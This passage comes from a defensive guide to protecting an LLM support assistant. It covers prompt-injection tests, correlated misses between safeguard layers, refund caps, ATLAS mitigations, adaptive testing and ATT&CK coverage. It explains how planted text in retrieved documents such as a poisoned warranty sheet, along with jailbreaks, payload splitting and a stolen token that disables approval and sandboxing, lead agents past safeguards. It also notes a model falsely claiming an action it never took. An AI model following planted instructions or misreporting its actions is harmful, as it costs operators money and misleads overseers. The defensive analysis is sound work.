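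They also leave the risk of poisoned training data to contracts with the model's supplier, so that they can concentrate on risks the system's owner can control. That limit is sensible, but a retailer that downloads free weights may have no such contract. It can use the combined analysis without these exclusions and add PHANTOM-B's questions about false answers and reliance. This is probably the best way to use the three approaches, because it keeps all the original STRIDE questions.

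### What the tests measured

Only STRIDE-AI has a published before-and-after test. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz attacked a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company and read customers' emails. The chatbot was built on Llama-3-8b, a small open-weights model. They ran 50 prompts in five categories three times each, for 150 responses. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the model strayed from its assigned purpose, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content.

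They then stripped markup from retrieved documents and added markers to show the model where each email began and ended.

| Attack category | Success before | Success after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload splitting (an instruction spread over several fragments) | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Role-play escalation | 85% | 20% | 65 points |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% | 65 points |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 10% | 65 points |
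| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| **All attacks** | **80%** | **15%** | **65 points** |

The figures of 85%, 75% and 15% can't be exact, because each category had 30 responses and none of these percentages gives a whole number of them. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain all three, and it makes little difference to so large an overall fall.

The large drop in direct jailbreaks is harder to explain, because both changes concern retrieved text and a direct jailbreak is normally in the user's own message. Perhaps the testers delivered all their attacks by email, or the new standing instructions contained more than the markers. The paper doesn't give the reason, so another team can't be sure which change to copy.

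The definition of success also doesn't distinguish between claiming to act and acting. In the paper's main example, the model's output included a claim that it had made a customer an administrator, followed by a list of users and passwords. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe this as carrying out commands, but they mention no tool through which the chatbot could have changed anyone's permissions. The whole response may be made up. The retailer's own tests should count false claims and real actions separately, because falsely announcing a refund is a nuisance but paying one loses money.

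A 15% success rate is also little comfort unless something limits the number of attempts. With ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 80% of the time.

The test is evidence for the two changes to the chatbot, not for the threat categories that STRIDE-AI adds. An analyst using ordinary STRIDE could have listed untrusted emails under tampering and chosen the same changes. Showing that STRIDE-AI is better at finding threats would require giving the same design to teams using each method and comparing what they found.

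*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Tartu, reports a less encouraging result for a different defence. It starts from the assets worth protecting, such as training data and model parameters, and identifies the threats to each. Its review of 45 sources produced 13 classes of attack with 24 variants. Karagjaur then tested Mistral Small 3.1, another open-weights model, with 100 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. The model produced harmful output for 78% of the applicable prompts without its official safety measure and for 70% with it.

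Treating the results as two independent samples of 100 gives a margin of error of about 12 points, which is larger than the eight-point difference, so the measure may have had no effect. Comparing the two responses to each prompt would give a more precise answer. The figures can't be compared with STRIDE-AI's because the models, prompts and definitions of success all differ, but they are a good reason to test a publisher's safety setting before relying on it.

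Karagjaur also scored the threat model 0.93 out of 1 for completeness, because six of its seven system assets were fully present in the real system. That score measures how well the asset list matched the software, so a threat model could score 1 and still miss the most important attack.

### Having a model write the threat model

Small companies often have nobody trained in threat modelling, so giving the job to a language model is tempting. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield for such companies. The tool uses generative AI to produce threats sorted by STRIDE, maps them to ATT&CK techniques, and draws on current information about software flaws and attacks. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 generated threats with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies.

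| Claim | Result | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The descriptions are less complex | Significant difference (p < 0.001) | Whether a readable description is right |
| They resemble the experts' threats | Significant similarity (p < 0.05) | Whether the threat exists in this design |
| The tool maps threats to ATT&CK | 85.4% success | Whether an expert would choose the same technique |

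Grofsky assessed complexity with a readability score, which depends on sentence and word length. That is a reasonable test for a tool meant for non-specialists, but a short, clear sentence about the wrong component would score well.

The comparison with experts used cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose an expert writes that an intruder could change refund amounts because the tool service does not check them, and a threat-modelling tool writes that an intruder could change refund amounts because the connection is unencrypted. The sentences are very similar, but they need different repairs, and only one may be true of the retailer's system. High similarity usefully shows that the tool covers the same subjects as the experts, but it does not show that the tool finds the same flaws.

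The 85.4% mapping rate also needs careful interpretation. Grofsky contrasts mapped with unmapped threats, which suggests that the rate measures how often the tool found a technique, not how often the technique was right. A tool that attached a technique to every threat would score 100% but be worse, because some threats, such as an invented returns deadline, have no correct ATT&CK mapping.

Tests that require a model to pick the right STRIDE category have a related weakness, because the categories overlap. A model may classify a stolen log as spoofing because of the API keys in it, or as information disclosure because of the chats. Marking either answer wrong would measure the model's agreement with whoever wrote the answer key.

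A more useful test would give a tool and several analysts the same unfamiliar design, then have other engineers check every reported threat on a running copy without knowing who reported it. It would count each side's confirmed threats, false alarms, and misses that the other side caught, and record the time people spent reviewing the results. AegisShield's similarity scores don't measure any of these. If the published case studies were in the underlying model's training data, the scores might also overstate how well the tool would do on a new system.

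People may also be too easily satisfied with what a tool produces. Shostack describes a student on one of his courses who called a model's diagram "pretty good" even though the class had already discussed trust boundaries and the diagram had none. The retailer can reduce this risk by having its developers write their own list before they see the tool's. They can then investigate anything the tool adds and ask why it missed any items that only they listed.

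## How layers of defence combine

Layered defence, or defence in depth, means placing controls so that an attacker must defeat several of them before doing harm. Security engineers have long recommended it, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that nobody says what a layer is worth. A layer's value depends on how it works and whether it stops attacks that the other layers miss.

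### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

Some controls, which Microsoft calls deterministic, enforce a rule whatever the model outputs. The refund tool service rejects refunds to a new card, the firewall blocks connections to unknown addresses, and the orchestrator stops when the token allowance runs out. An attacker who fully controlled the model's output would still need a flaw in the code or a gap in the rule to get past these measures.

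Probabilistic controls work only some of the time. They include the model's training to refuse planted instructions, classifiers that screen incoming text for injections, filters that look for private data in the output, and people who approve refunds. The retailer needs these controls because a classifier can sometimes recognise dangerous advice about a kettle, which a spending cap can't do.

A fixed rule can still let dangerous actions through. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a layer of 174 text patterns that always gives the same verdict on the same input. The layer missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a test set from a field its rules did not cover. The patterns describe what dangerous actions look like, and an attacker can write one that looks different. The £50 refund limit applies to the payment itself, so rewording the request does not get around it.

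Output filters can be of either type. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), output filtering alone prevented every leak across 15,000 attacks on models that held secrets. A program can search reliably for a secret it has been given, such as the order number of the retailer's canary record, but is much less reliable at recognising every private detail a customer might mention.

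### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose the retailer has three probabilistic layers, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are unrelated, the calculation is:

```
Attacks that pass all three:
  0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

At least one success in 1,000 attempts:
  1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%
```

The result looks very different if an attack that passes the first layer passes each later one half the time:

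```
Attacks that pass all three:
  0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%

At least one success in 100 attempts:
  1 − 0.975^100 = 92%
```

The second set of layers lets through 25 times as many attacks as the first. A team that tested each layer separately could not tell the two sets apart, because every layer might still miss 10% of attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that see the same input. Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses:

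```
Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

For two layers that each miss 10%:
  ρ = 0      1%
  ρ = 0.44   5%
  ρ = 1     10%
```

The second layer adds some protection in every case but the last. At a correlation of 0.44 it halves the number of successful attacks, which may be worth having. But a team that expected a tenfold reduction would underestimate the number of successful attacks by a factor of five.

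### Layers that miss the same attacks

Yang measured how much real layers overlap on 560 AI agent actions that a good defence should have blocked. The test used the text patterns and LLM judges, which are language models prompted to decide whether an action may go ahead.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if unrelated | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
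| Text patterns and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge missed about half of what the first had missed, as in the calculation above. A third judge from the same company helped even less, missing 26 of the 29 actions that had passed the first two. If the three judges' misses had been unrelated, only about one action in the whole test would have passed all three. Judges from other companies brought no clear improvement.

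The text patterns added more because they missed different actions. However, the measured rate for that pair rests on only seven joint misses, and the patterns and judges overlapped much more on another research team's set of commands. Nobody in the test adapted the actions to evade the defences. The result is a good reason to combine different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that their failures are independent.

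Making one layer more accurate may not improve the whole defence. Adding patterns for cloud systems to one layer cut that layer's misses by a fifth, but the new patterns caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. In Yang's figures, an action also counts as caught if a judge refers it to a person. Counting one judge's referrals as misses raises its miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%, so the lower rate depends on someone reviewing those referrals.

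Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on an older open-weights model, Vicuna-7B. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had clearly more diverse failures than two runs of the same attack with no safeguard. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests get through more easily than others, so even safeguards with different designs can fail on the same requests. One safeguard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, reduced the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six had no clear effect, so the seven layers gave little more protection than one. The classifier let 19% of attacks through when a second attack method was used.

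### Retries

The calculations for 100 and 1,000 attempts treat attempts as independent, which overstates the attacker's chances. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. Even so, the success rate with a hundred attempts was 13 times the rate with one. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that also tested Opus 4.5, but this lowers the starting rate without removing the advantage of repeated attempts.

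Limiting retries is therefore a useful control by itself. If 2.5% of attempts succeed and the gateway suspends an account after five attempts, the chance of success per account is about 12% instead of 92%. This works against someone typing attacks into the chat window.

When an attack comes from a poisoned warranty sheet, customers trigger it by asking about the kettle, so suspending them would mostly punish innocent people. The orchestrator should instead withdraw any document that keeps appearing in blocked conversations and alert staff to read it.

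### Layers on the refund path

The next table places six controls along the path from the altered warranty sheet to the payment.

| Where it acts | Control | Type | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document index | A person approves each new version | Probabilistic | An instruction the approver overlooks |
| Prompt | An injection classifier | Probabilistic | Wording the classifier does not recognise |
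| Model | Training to ignore planted instructions | Probabilistic | The same text, on some runs |
| Orchestrator | No refund tool until the customer files a claim | Deterministic | An accomplice's false claim |
| Refund tool service | £50 limit on each automatic refund | Deterministic | Many small refunds |
| Refund tool service | Daily cap on all automatic refunds | Deterministic | Nothing until the next day |

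Suppose all three probabilistic controls fail, and 2,000 people a day file false claims that bring the altered sheet into the prompt. At £50 each, the claims would cost the retailer £100,000 a day. The claim form doesn't stop them, and the £50 limit applies only to each claim. A daily cap of £5,000 is the only control in the table that limits the total, however many people take part.

The daily cap limits losses while staff look for the cause. The retailer can lose at most the cap multiplied by the number of days before staff remove the sheet, so three days would cost up to £15,000. Staff would remove it sooner if they compared refund rates between versions of a document.

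A cap for each product would work even better, because a warranty sheet usually covers only one product. With a £500 daily limit on automatic kettle refunds, the same attack would cost a tenth as much, and customers with broken toasters would still get their money. With either kind of cap, the tool service has to keep the running total itself.

### Choosing controls with D3FEND and ATLAS

A team can start with D3FEND for the ordinary techniques on a path. It connects countermeasures to attacks through what they both act on, such as a password, a file or a network connection. MITRE's *D3FEND Resources* includes a tool that finds ATT&CK techniques in pasted text and recommends countermeasures. The retailer could paste in its notes on the warranty-sheet attack, then use another of MITRE's mappings to find the matching controls in NIST's SP 800-53.

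D3FEND is less helpful with the model. Version 1.4.0, from March 2026, uses ATT&CK 18.1, which predates both of ATT&CK's prompt injection techniques. MITRE added ATLAS techniques to D3FEND in December 2025, but some may lack a direct countermeasure, as Hasan and colleagues noted of some ATT&CK techniques.

ATLAS has its own mitigations for AI systems. The examples here show how the retailer might apply some of them.

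| ATLAS mitigation | Use in the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004) | A quota for each account |
| Limit AI Workload Resource Consumption (AML.M0036) | Limits on the model runs, tool calls and spending that one message can cause |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data (AML.M0030) | Staff approval for a refund when a supplier's text is in the prompt |
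| Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032) | Separate machines and network rules for the model server and refund tool |
| Input and Output Validation for AI Agent Components (AML.M0033) | Code outside the model that checks the order, item and amount |
| Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020) | Classifiers, pattern filters or permission checks |

A team still has to work out how each mitigation would affect its own attack path. MITRE warns that query limits may not help against attacks that need few requests, and poisoning the index takes only one upload. Restricting tool use when untrusted data is in the context would stop the refund attack. But nearly every conversation about a faulty product retrieves a supplier's document, so applying the restriction strictly would send almost every refund to staff. MITRE allows the restriction to depend on the possible consequences, which would let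 the retailer keep automating small refunds.

The "Guardrails" entry is the most likely to mislead, because MITRE's description covers deterministic controls, such as permission checks and lists of allowed values, as well as classifiers and LLM judges. A plan with guardrails at every stage could therefore contain no deterministic controls.

### Techniques that many paths share

A team that lists the techniques in each attack path can count how many paths use each technique. A control on a technique that appears in many paths protects against several attacks.

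MITRE (2026) used this approach in its February investigation of OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. It combined four cases into one graph:

- a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed to the internet, with credentials for other services;
- a researcher published a poisoned add-on that could run commands on users' machines;
- a malicious link let an attacker take over the computer after one click;
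- a web page planted lasting instructions that put the agent under remote control.

The recurring techniques were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls techniques like these chokepoints that adversaries rely on. This claim goes further than the evidence, since ATLAS records all four cases as exercises by researchers. The graph shows several ways to compromise OpenClaw, but not which ones criminals prefer.

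The most common technique is not always the best place for a control. Many attack paths through the support assistant begin with indirect prompt injection, which no known control blocks reliably. Tool invocation comes next on the paths that lead to a payment or a data leak, and ordinary code can restrict it. In February, MITRE recommended no mitigation for changes to an agent's configuration and marked the question as under investigation.

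The malicious link also shows how layers can fail together. The attacker used a stolen token to change OpenClaw's settings, which turned off user confirmation and let commands run outside the container meant to isolate them. Both approval and isolation depended on settings that one token could change, even though they look like separate layers in a diagram. The retailer should look for the same weakness in its own controls. If one administrator's account can raise the refund cap, disable the classifier and turn off the alerts, stealing that account is enough to defeat all three.

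### Tests of combined defences

In recent tests, combining defences usually helped and added little overhead, but the benefit varied widely. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combined message signing, text cleaning, restricted privileges and anomaly detection in a multi-agent system. The injection success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%, and responses took 4.7% longer. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), 11.3% of attacks still succeeded against three layers together, a lower rate than against any two of them.

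*Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports on a filter that added 2.5 milliseconds of latency and blocked none of 111 harmless questions. However, it let through 171 of 369 injections (46%). Such a filter could be an acceptable first layer, but it would be weak justification for giving the tutor access to students' records.

Average success rates can also hide which attacks get through. The content filter in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) cut the success of simple attacks by 78% but cut the success of sophisticated attacks by only 42%. A final check on the model's response stopped about 60% of the attacks that passed the first two layers. The whole defence added about 2.1% to response time.

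Short tests can be misleading too. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the leak rate of one prompt-based defence rose from 0.4% over 25 rounds to 3.8% over 277. Combining several defences that relied on the model did not prevent leaks but made them much less serious. The worst leak scored 0.10 on the paper's severity scale, whereas each defence alone had allowed a leak that scored at least 0.9.

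Architectural defences restrict what an agent can do instead of recognising malicious text. One of them, CaMeL, runs the agent's plan through an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before any tool call. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard test for agents with tools, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It blocked every injection of the kind it was designed to stop, but used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

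Narisetty and colleagues ran their own test of Progent, which checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. The agent used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so these figures are weak evidence of how well Progent would work with stronger models.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) compared nine defences and found that those supervising an agent's actions held up against attacks that broke a set boundary, but needed up to three times as much computation. Every type of defence failed against attacks that fitted the context and influenced the agent's reasoning. For the retailer, a warranty sheet that falsely states ten years' cover is such an attack, because the resulting refund breaks no rule about tools.

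Attackers who know a defence and adapt to it have defeated most of the filters and trained defences that looked strong against fixed attacks.

### The cost of another layer

More layers bring more code to maintain, more delay and more things that can fail. They also refuse more legitimate requests, because any one layer can block a customer. If three layers each wrongly block 2% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block almost 6%. The actual rate can be higher than such estimates. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from separate tests of their seven safeguards that the combination would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%.

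How much delay a defence adds depends heavily on its design. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that reruns parts of a task to check whether outside text has changed the agent's behaviour. During attacks, it roughly doubled the tokens used and increased the average time per task from 26 to 50 seconds, long enough that a customer waiting for an answer would probably give up.

New layers can also have security flaws. The LiteLLM gateways that attackers exploited were meant to control access to models, and a model that screens text for injections can itself be vulnerable to them.

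These objections are strong against adding another language model that reads the same text as the others, but much weaker against a refund cap in a service that already handles every payment. Some controls even make the system simpler. To limit excessive agency, the risk of giving a model too much power to act, OWASP advises reducing the number of tools, what each can do and what each may access, which leaves less software to defend. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP moved this risk from sixth place to third in its 2026 list.

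A layer's position also affects its cost. At the token price used earlier, an LLM judge that reread the 4,000-token prompt on both model runs would double the input cost of a refund, from 0.9 to 1.8 cents. A judge that read only the refund request, about 200 tokens, would add less than 3%. It would have less of the conversation to work from, but would be harder to influence with a planted document.

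The retailer can decide whether to keep a layer by running the same attacks and ordinary questions with and without it. It should remove a layer that stops nothing the others miss but delays or refuses genuine customers. The team also has to decide what happens when each remaining layer breaks. If the refund tool service can't read the day's running total, for example, it should send every refund to staff until it can.

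## Adaptive defence compared with a compliance checklist

The refund controls suit the support assistant as it works today, but next month the developers may add a tool, the publisher may release a new model, or an attacker may find wording that the classifier misses. Adaptive defence is a set of controls that a team tests and revises as the system and the attacks on it change. A compliance checklist is a fixed list of controls that an organisation must show are present, which it can do without ever attacking its own system.

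### One turn of the cycle

The adaptive cycle has five steps: detect, investigate, update the threat model, change a control and test again. Suppose a jump in refunds after conversations that retrieved the newest version of a kettle's warranty sheet triggers an alert. An analyst uses the request numbers to trace the payments back to the sheet and finds a planted instruction in it. Someone had added it after guessing the password to the manufacturer's upload account.

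The threat model already described this attack, but its entry relied on a member of staff reading each new sheet before approving it. The analyst learns that the approver had 40 sheets to review that afternoon and saw only a summary of the changes. The team corrects the entry, raises its likelihood rating, and finds two other entries that rely on the same approver, one for product manuals and one for recall notices.

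The team then requires suppliers to log in with a second factor and has staff approve every refund on a product for two days after its warranty sheet changes. Finally, a tester plants the same instruction in a copy of the index and checks that the assistant can no longer pay a refund.

Updating the threat model is easy to skip because the emergency is over by then. If the analyst had deleted the sheet and closed the alert, the retailer would have fixed one document and kept trusting an approval step that didn't work.

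### Events that should start the cycle

A team that waits for alerts will learn about most weaknesses from attackers. Five kinds of event should start the cycle.

| Event | What the team re-examines | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | The STRIDE cells for the tool and its flows, and any attack path that could now reach it | Whether planted text can trigger the tool |
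| A new model version | Every control that depends on the model's behaviour | All stored attacks, plus ordinary questions |
| A new data source, such as product reviews | Who can write to it, and which conversations retrieve it | Planted text in the new source |
| An incident, at the retailer or at another user of the same software | The assumption that failed, and other entries that share it | The attack as it happened |
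| A new technique in ATT&CK or ATLAS | Whether any component meets the technique's conditions | A harmless version of the technique |

Of these, only new framework releases follow a calendar. MITRE's *Version History* shows a major release of ATT&CK every April and October since October 2023, and ATLAS now has monthly releases. The amount to read is manageable. For example, the Enterprise collection grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques between the April and October 2026 releases.

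For the other events, the team can attach the review to something developers already do. For example, the build system can block the release of a new model version until the stored attacks have run. Companies that call a provider's model over the internet may not hear about every change to it, so they also need to run these attacks on a schedule.

### From a detection strategy to an alert

MITRE added detection strategies and analytics to ATT&CK in version 18, in October 2025. Kovacs (2025), in *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, counts them among the most significant changes in that release. To write an alert, an analyst finds the strategy for a technique, picks the analytic for the right platform, and locates the log with the data that analytic needs. The analyst then substitutes the retailer's field names and normal values, and runs the query on old logs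 to see how often the alert would have fired.

The retailer might end up with alerts like these:

| Technique | Log | What triggers the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Logins and edits in the document index | A staff account edits a warranty sheet from a device it has never used |
| Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002) | The cloud company's record of changed settings | Anyone stops or narrows the logging |
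| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | The orchestrator's record of each exchange | A refund request follows a supplier's passage, and the customer reported no fault |
| Financial Theft (T1657) | The refund tool service's own record | Refunds linked to one document version pass a threshold |

ATT&CK is most useful for the first two alerts, because thousands of companies have similar accounts and cloud settings. It may have no detection strategies for some newer techniques. Version 19 had 697 strategies for 697 techniques and sub-techniques. Version 20 has 703 strategies for 706, and each strategy belongs to only one of them, so at least three have none. The team should check whether the prompt injection techniques are among them.

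A general catalogue also can't supply the normal refund rate for a kettle. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues say that commercial products leave some techniques undetected partly because detecting them requires knowledge of the customer's own environment.

The retailer has to choose its own threshold for the last alert. If 50 documents each appear in 200 conversations a day, and 2% of those conversations normally end in a refund, each document would normally be associated with four refunds a day.

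```
Alert at 10 refunds:
  Chance for one document on a normal day = 0.75%
  False alarms from 50 documents          = 0.37 a day

Alert at 15 refunds:
  Chance for one document on a normal day = 0.0015%
  False alarms from 50 documents          = 0.00075 a day
```

The lower threshold produces a false alarm every two or three days, while the higher one produces fewer than one in three years. If a planted instruction raised the refund rate to 30%, the higher threshold would delay the alert by about 17 conversations. The delay would allow five extra refunds, costing at most £250 under the £50 limit, which is worth accepting to avoid so many false alarms. The calculation assumes that customers' refunds are independent of one another. A faulty batch of kettles would break that assumption and set off the alert, but the retailer would want to know about that too.

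### Turning an attack into a repeated test

After the incident, the team keeps the altered warranty sheet as a test file. The test passes only if the refund tool service pays nothing and the alert identifies the right document within ten minutes. The team should record the two results separately, because the refund limit might work when the alert doesn't fire, and the next attack might get around the limit.

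Each test needs many trial conversations, since the model may follow the instruction in only some of them. At the token price used earlier, 200 trial refunds cost less than $2. Testers need to reword the instruction from time to time, or the team will gradually tune its classifier to recognise one sentence.

Splunk, which makes software for searching logs, publishes a detection rule for prompt injection in Model Context Protocol traffic, along with a recorded log. Users can replay the log to check that the rule still fires after an edit, but they can't use it to test whether the assistant would resist the attack, because no model runs during the replay. The rule looks for stock phrases, which an attacker can easily avoid.

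The retailer can test the assistant itself before each release. Wilson's *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (2025) proposes automated tests of prompt injection defences at the build stage. The attack scripts that Cunningham and Dotter describe let the user choose the model, so the retailer could run the same attack against the old and new versions of its model. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* recommends regularly testing detections with libraries of recorded attacker behaviour. The training organisation SANS warns that a rule that was solid three years ago may miss today's variant entirely, and adds that most teams give this maintenance low priority.

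### What three checklists require

Companies that run AI systems commonly measure themselves against NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 15 of the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Article 15 covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

| Document | Main security requirements | Status in late 2026 |
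|---|---|---|
| NIST framework, version 1.0 (2023) | Evaluate and document the system's security and resilience (Measure 2.7). Carry out plans for monitoring after deployment, incident response, recovery and change management (Manage 4.1) | Voluntary, with no certificate from NIST |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Assess AI risks at planned intervals. Hold internal audits and management reviews. Decide when to keep event logs, and keep them at least while the system is in use | Voluntary, with certificates from independent auditors |
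| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Maintain an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data or models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality | Law, but not yet in application for high-risk systems |

The EU postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The support assistant probably falls outside both groups, though it could fall within the first if the retailer used it to decide which customers may pay in instalments. Since 2 August 2026, the retailer has had to tell customers that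 they are talking to an AI system.

"Appropriate" cybersecurity is hard to audit without a more detailed standard. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standardisation committee time to publish standards that explain how to comply. But the new dates are fixed, as Legal 500 points out, so the requirements will apply even if the standards are late.

One transitional rule could discourage improvement. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, so a company could avoid the requirements by leaving an old design alone. A routine security patch is unlikely to count as a significant change, but rebuilding the way an assistant uses tools might.

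ISO/IEC 42001 requires continual improvement, NIST expects monitoring while a system is in use, and Article 15 covers a system's whole life. A company turns these three documents into checklists when it gathers evidence for its annual audit and then ignores that evidence until the next audit.

### The two approaches side by side

| | Compliance checklist | Adaptive defence |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is each required control present? | Does the control stop this attack on this version of the system? |
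| Evidence | Policies, settings, records of reviews | Results of attacks, alerts and investigations |
| Timing | Before a sale or certificate, then usually once a year | After each change or incident, with scheduled tests in between |
| Typical failure | A control exists but doesn't work, or protects the wrong path | The team tests attacks it finds interesting and neglects basic controls |

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, argues for the adaptive approach in an article by the security company ReversingLabs. A reviewer can inspect ordinary software before approving it, Maccherone says, but an agent produces its behaviour anew on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. Maccherone recommends better feedback, which means detecting failures quickly, finding their cause and stopping them from recurring, but expects most security professionals to add another approval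 step instead.

The argument for adaptive defence is strong for the model's behaviour but weaker for the code around it. An engineer can inspect the refund tool service's £50 limit before release, and the limit works on the first attack, whereas feedback arrives only after the retailer has lost some money.

### How "logging is enabled" passes an audit

Suppose an auditor checks the retailer against the event-log requirement in ISO/IEC 42001. The retailer provides the settings page showing that logging is on, a policy on how long to keep the logs, and a sample of last week's entries. The auditor correctly passes the item.

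The developers designed that log before the refund tool existed. It holds each customer's message and the assistant's final answer. The tool service writes a separate log of orders, amounts and times. Neither log records the passages the orchestrator retrieved or the request the model generated.

Now an analyst has to explain £4,000 of unexpected kettle refunds. She can match each payment to a conversation through the customer's account, and she finds polite questions about descaling. Every refund went to the right card for a real order. Nothing connects the payments to the warranty sheet, so she will probably conclude that the model has a fault. The planted text stays in the index, and the refunds continue.

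An adaptive team would find the gap by running the attack on a copy of the system and giving the logs to an analyst who doesn't know the attack method. The analyst would have an hour to identify the document responsible. When the analyst failed, the developers would add the retrieved passages, the document versions and a shared request number to the logs. A nightly test would then make a trial refund and check that one search returns the document, the model's request and the payment.

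The auditor can use this work too. Next year's checklist could require the retailer to take any refund from the previous week and show which documents were in the prompt, instead of confirming that logging is enabled. This check takes longer than looking at a settings page, but it still has a yes-or-no answer.

### ATT&CK heatmaps

Security teams often display ATT&CK as a grid and colour a technique green if at least one detection rule is labelled with it. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, explains why two organisations can have the same green square but very different defences. An attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, the registry, a command-line program or a task definition file. Feffer calls each distinct way of performing a technique an implementation. A team whose rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations has an implementation coverage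 of 2/8, even though the square is green.

The retailer can measure its coverage of indirect prompt injection this way. Outsiders' text can reach the prompt through warranty sheets, product reviews, support tickets, saved notes and tool results. An alert that looks only for suppliers' passages covers one of these five routes.

Feffer also measures how hard a detection is to evade (robustness) and how well it separates attacks from normal activity (precision). A rule that searches for stock phrases is easy to evade by rewording. An alert on refund rates is more robust, because thieves can stay below the threshold only by stealing less. Feffer's accompanying free calculator relies on field-by-field data for two sources of Windows logs, neither of which records refund requests, so the retailer can use the measures but has to calculate them itself.

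Commercial products have the same problem with coverage. Virkud and colleagues studied the detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic as of October 2022. Each product covered between 48% and 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. When the researchers excluded low- and medium-risk rules, which analysts are less likely to act on, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products.

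The researchers also compared 37 threats, such as particular malware families, that at least two rule sets named. Vendors often attached different techniques to the same threat, and each choice was defensible. A buyer who compares two heatmaps may therefore be seeing a difference in labelling. The percentages are now four years old, but the inconsistency probably persists because people still choose many of these labels by judgement.

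### Stale labels after version 19

A new version of ATT&CK can change a heatmap while the defences stay the same. In version 19, released in April 2026, MITRE replaced the Defense Evasion tactic with Stealth and Defense Impairment, and gave Stealth the old tactic's identifier, TA0005. Most of the old techniques went to one of the two new tactics, and a few moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

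Elastic explains that each stored alert keeps its own copy of the rule's label, so correcting a rule affects only future alerts. A dashboard that filters on TA0005 will mix old alerts for Defense Evasion with new ones for Stealth and omit new alerts for Defense Impairment. Nothing on the dashboard will look broken, so a manager who sees the count fall in May might credit the team, when some of the alerts had moved to TA0112.

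Elastic updates the labels on its own rules, but customers have to correct the labels on rules they wrote. Its coverage grid leaves out custom rules that carry a deprecated label, even though those rules may still catch an intruder.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The number of techniques attackers use is also a poor way to judge them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

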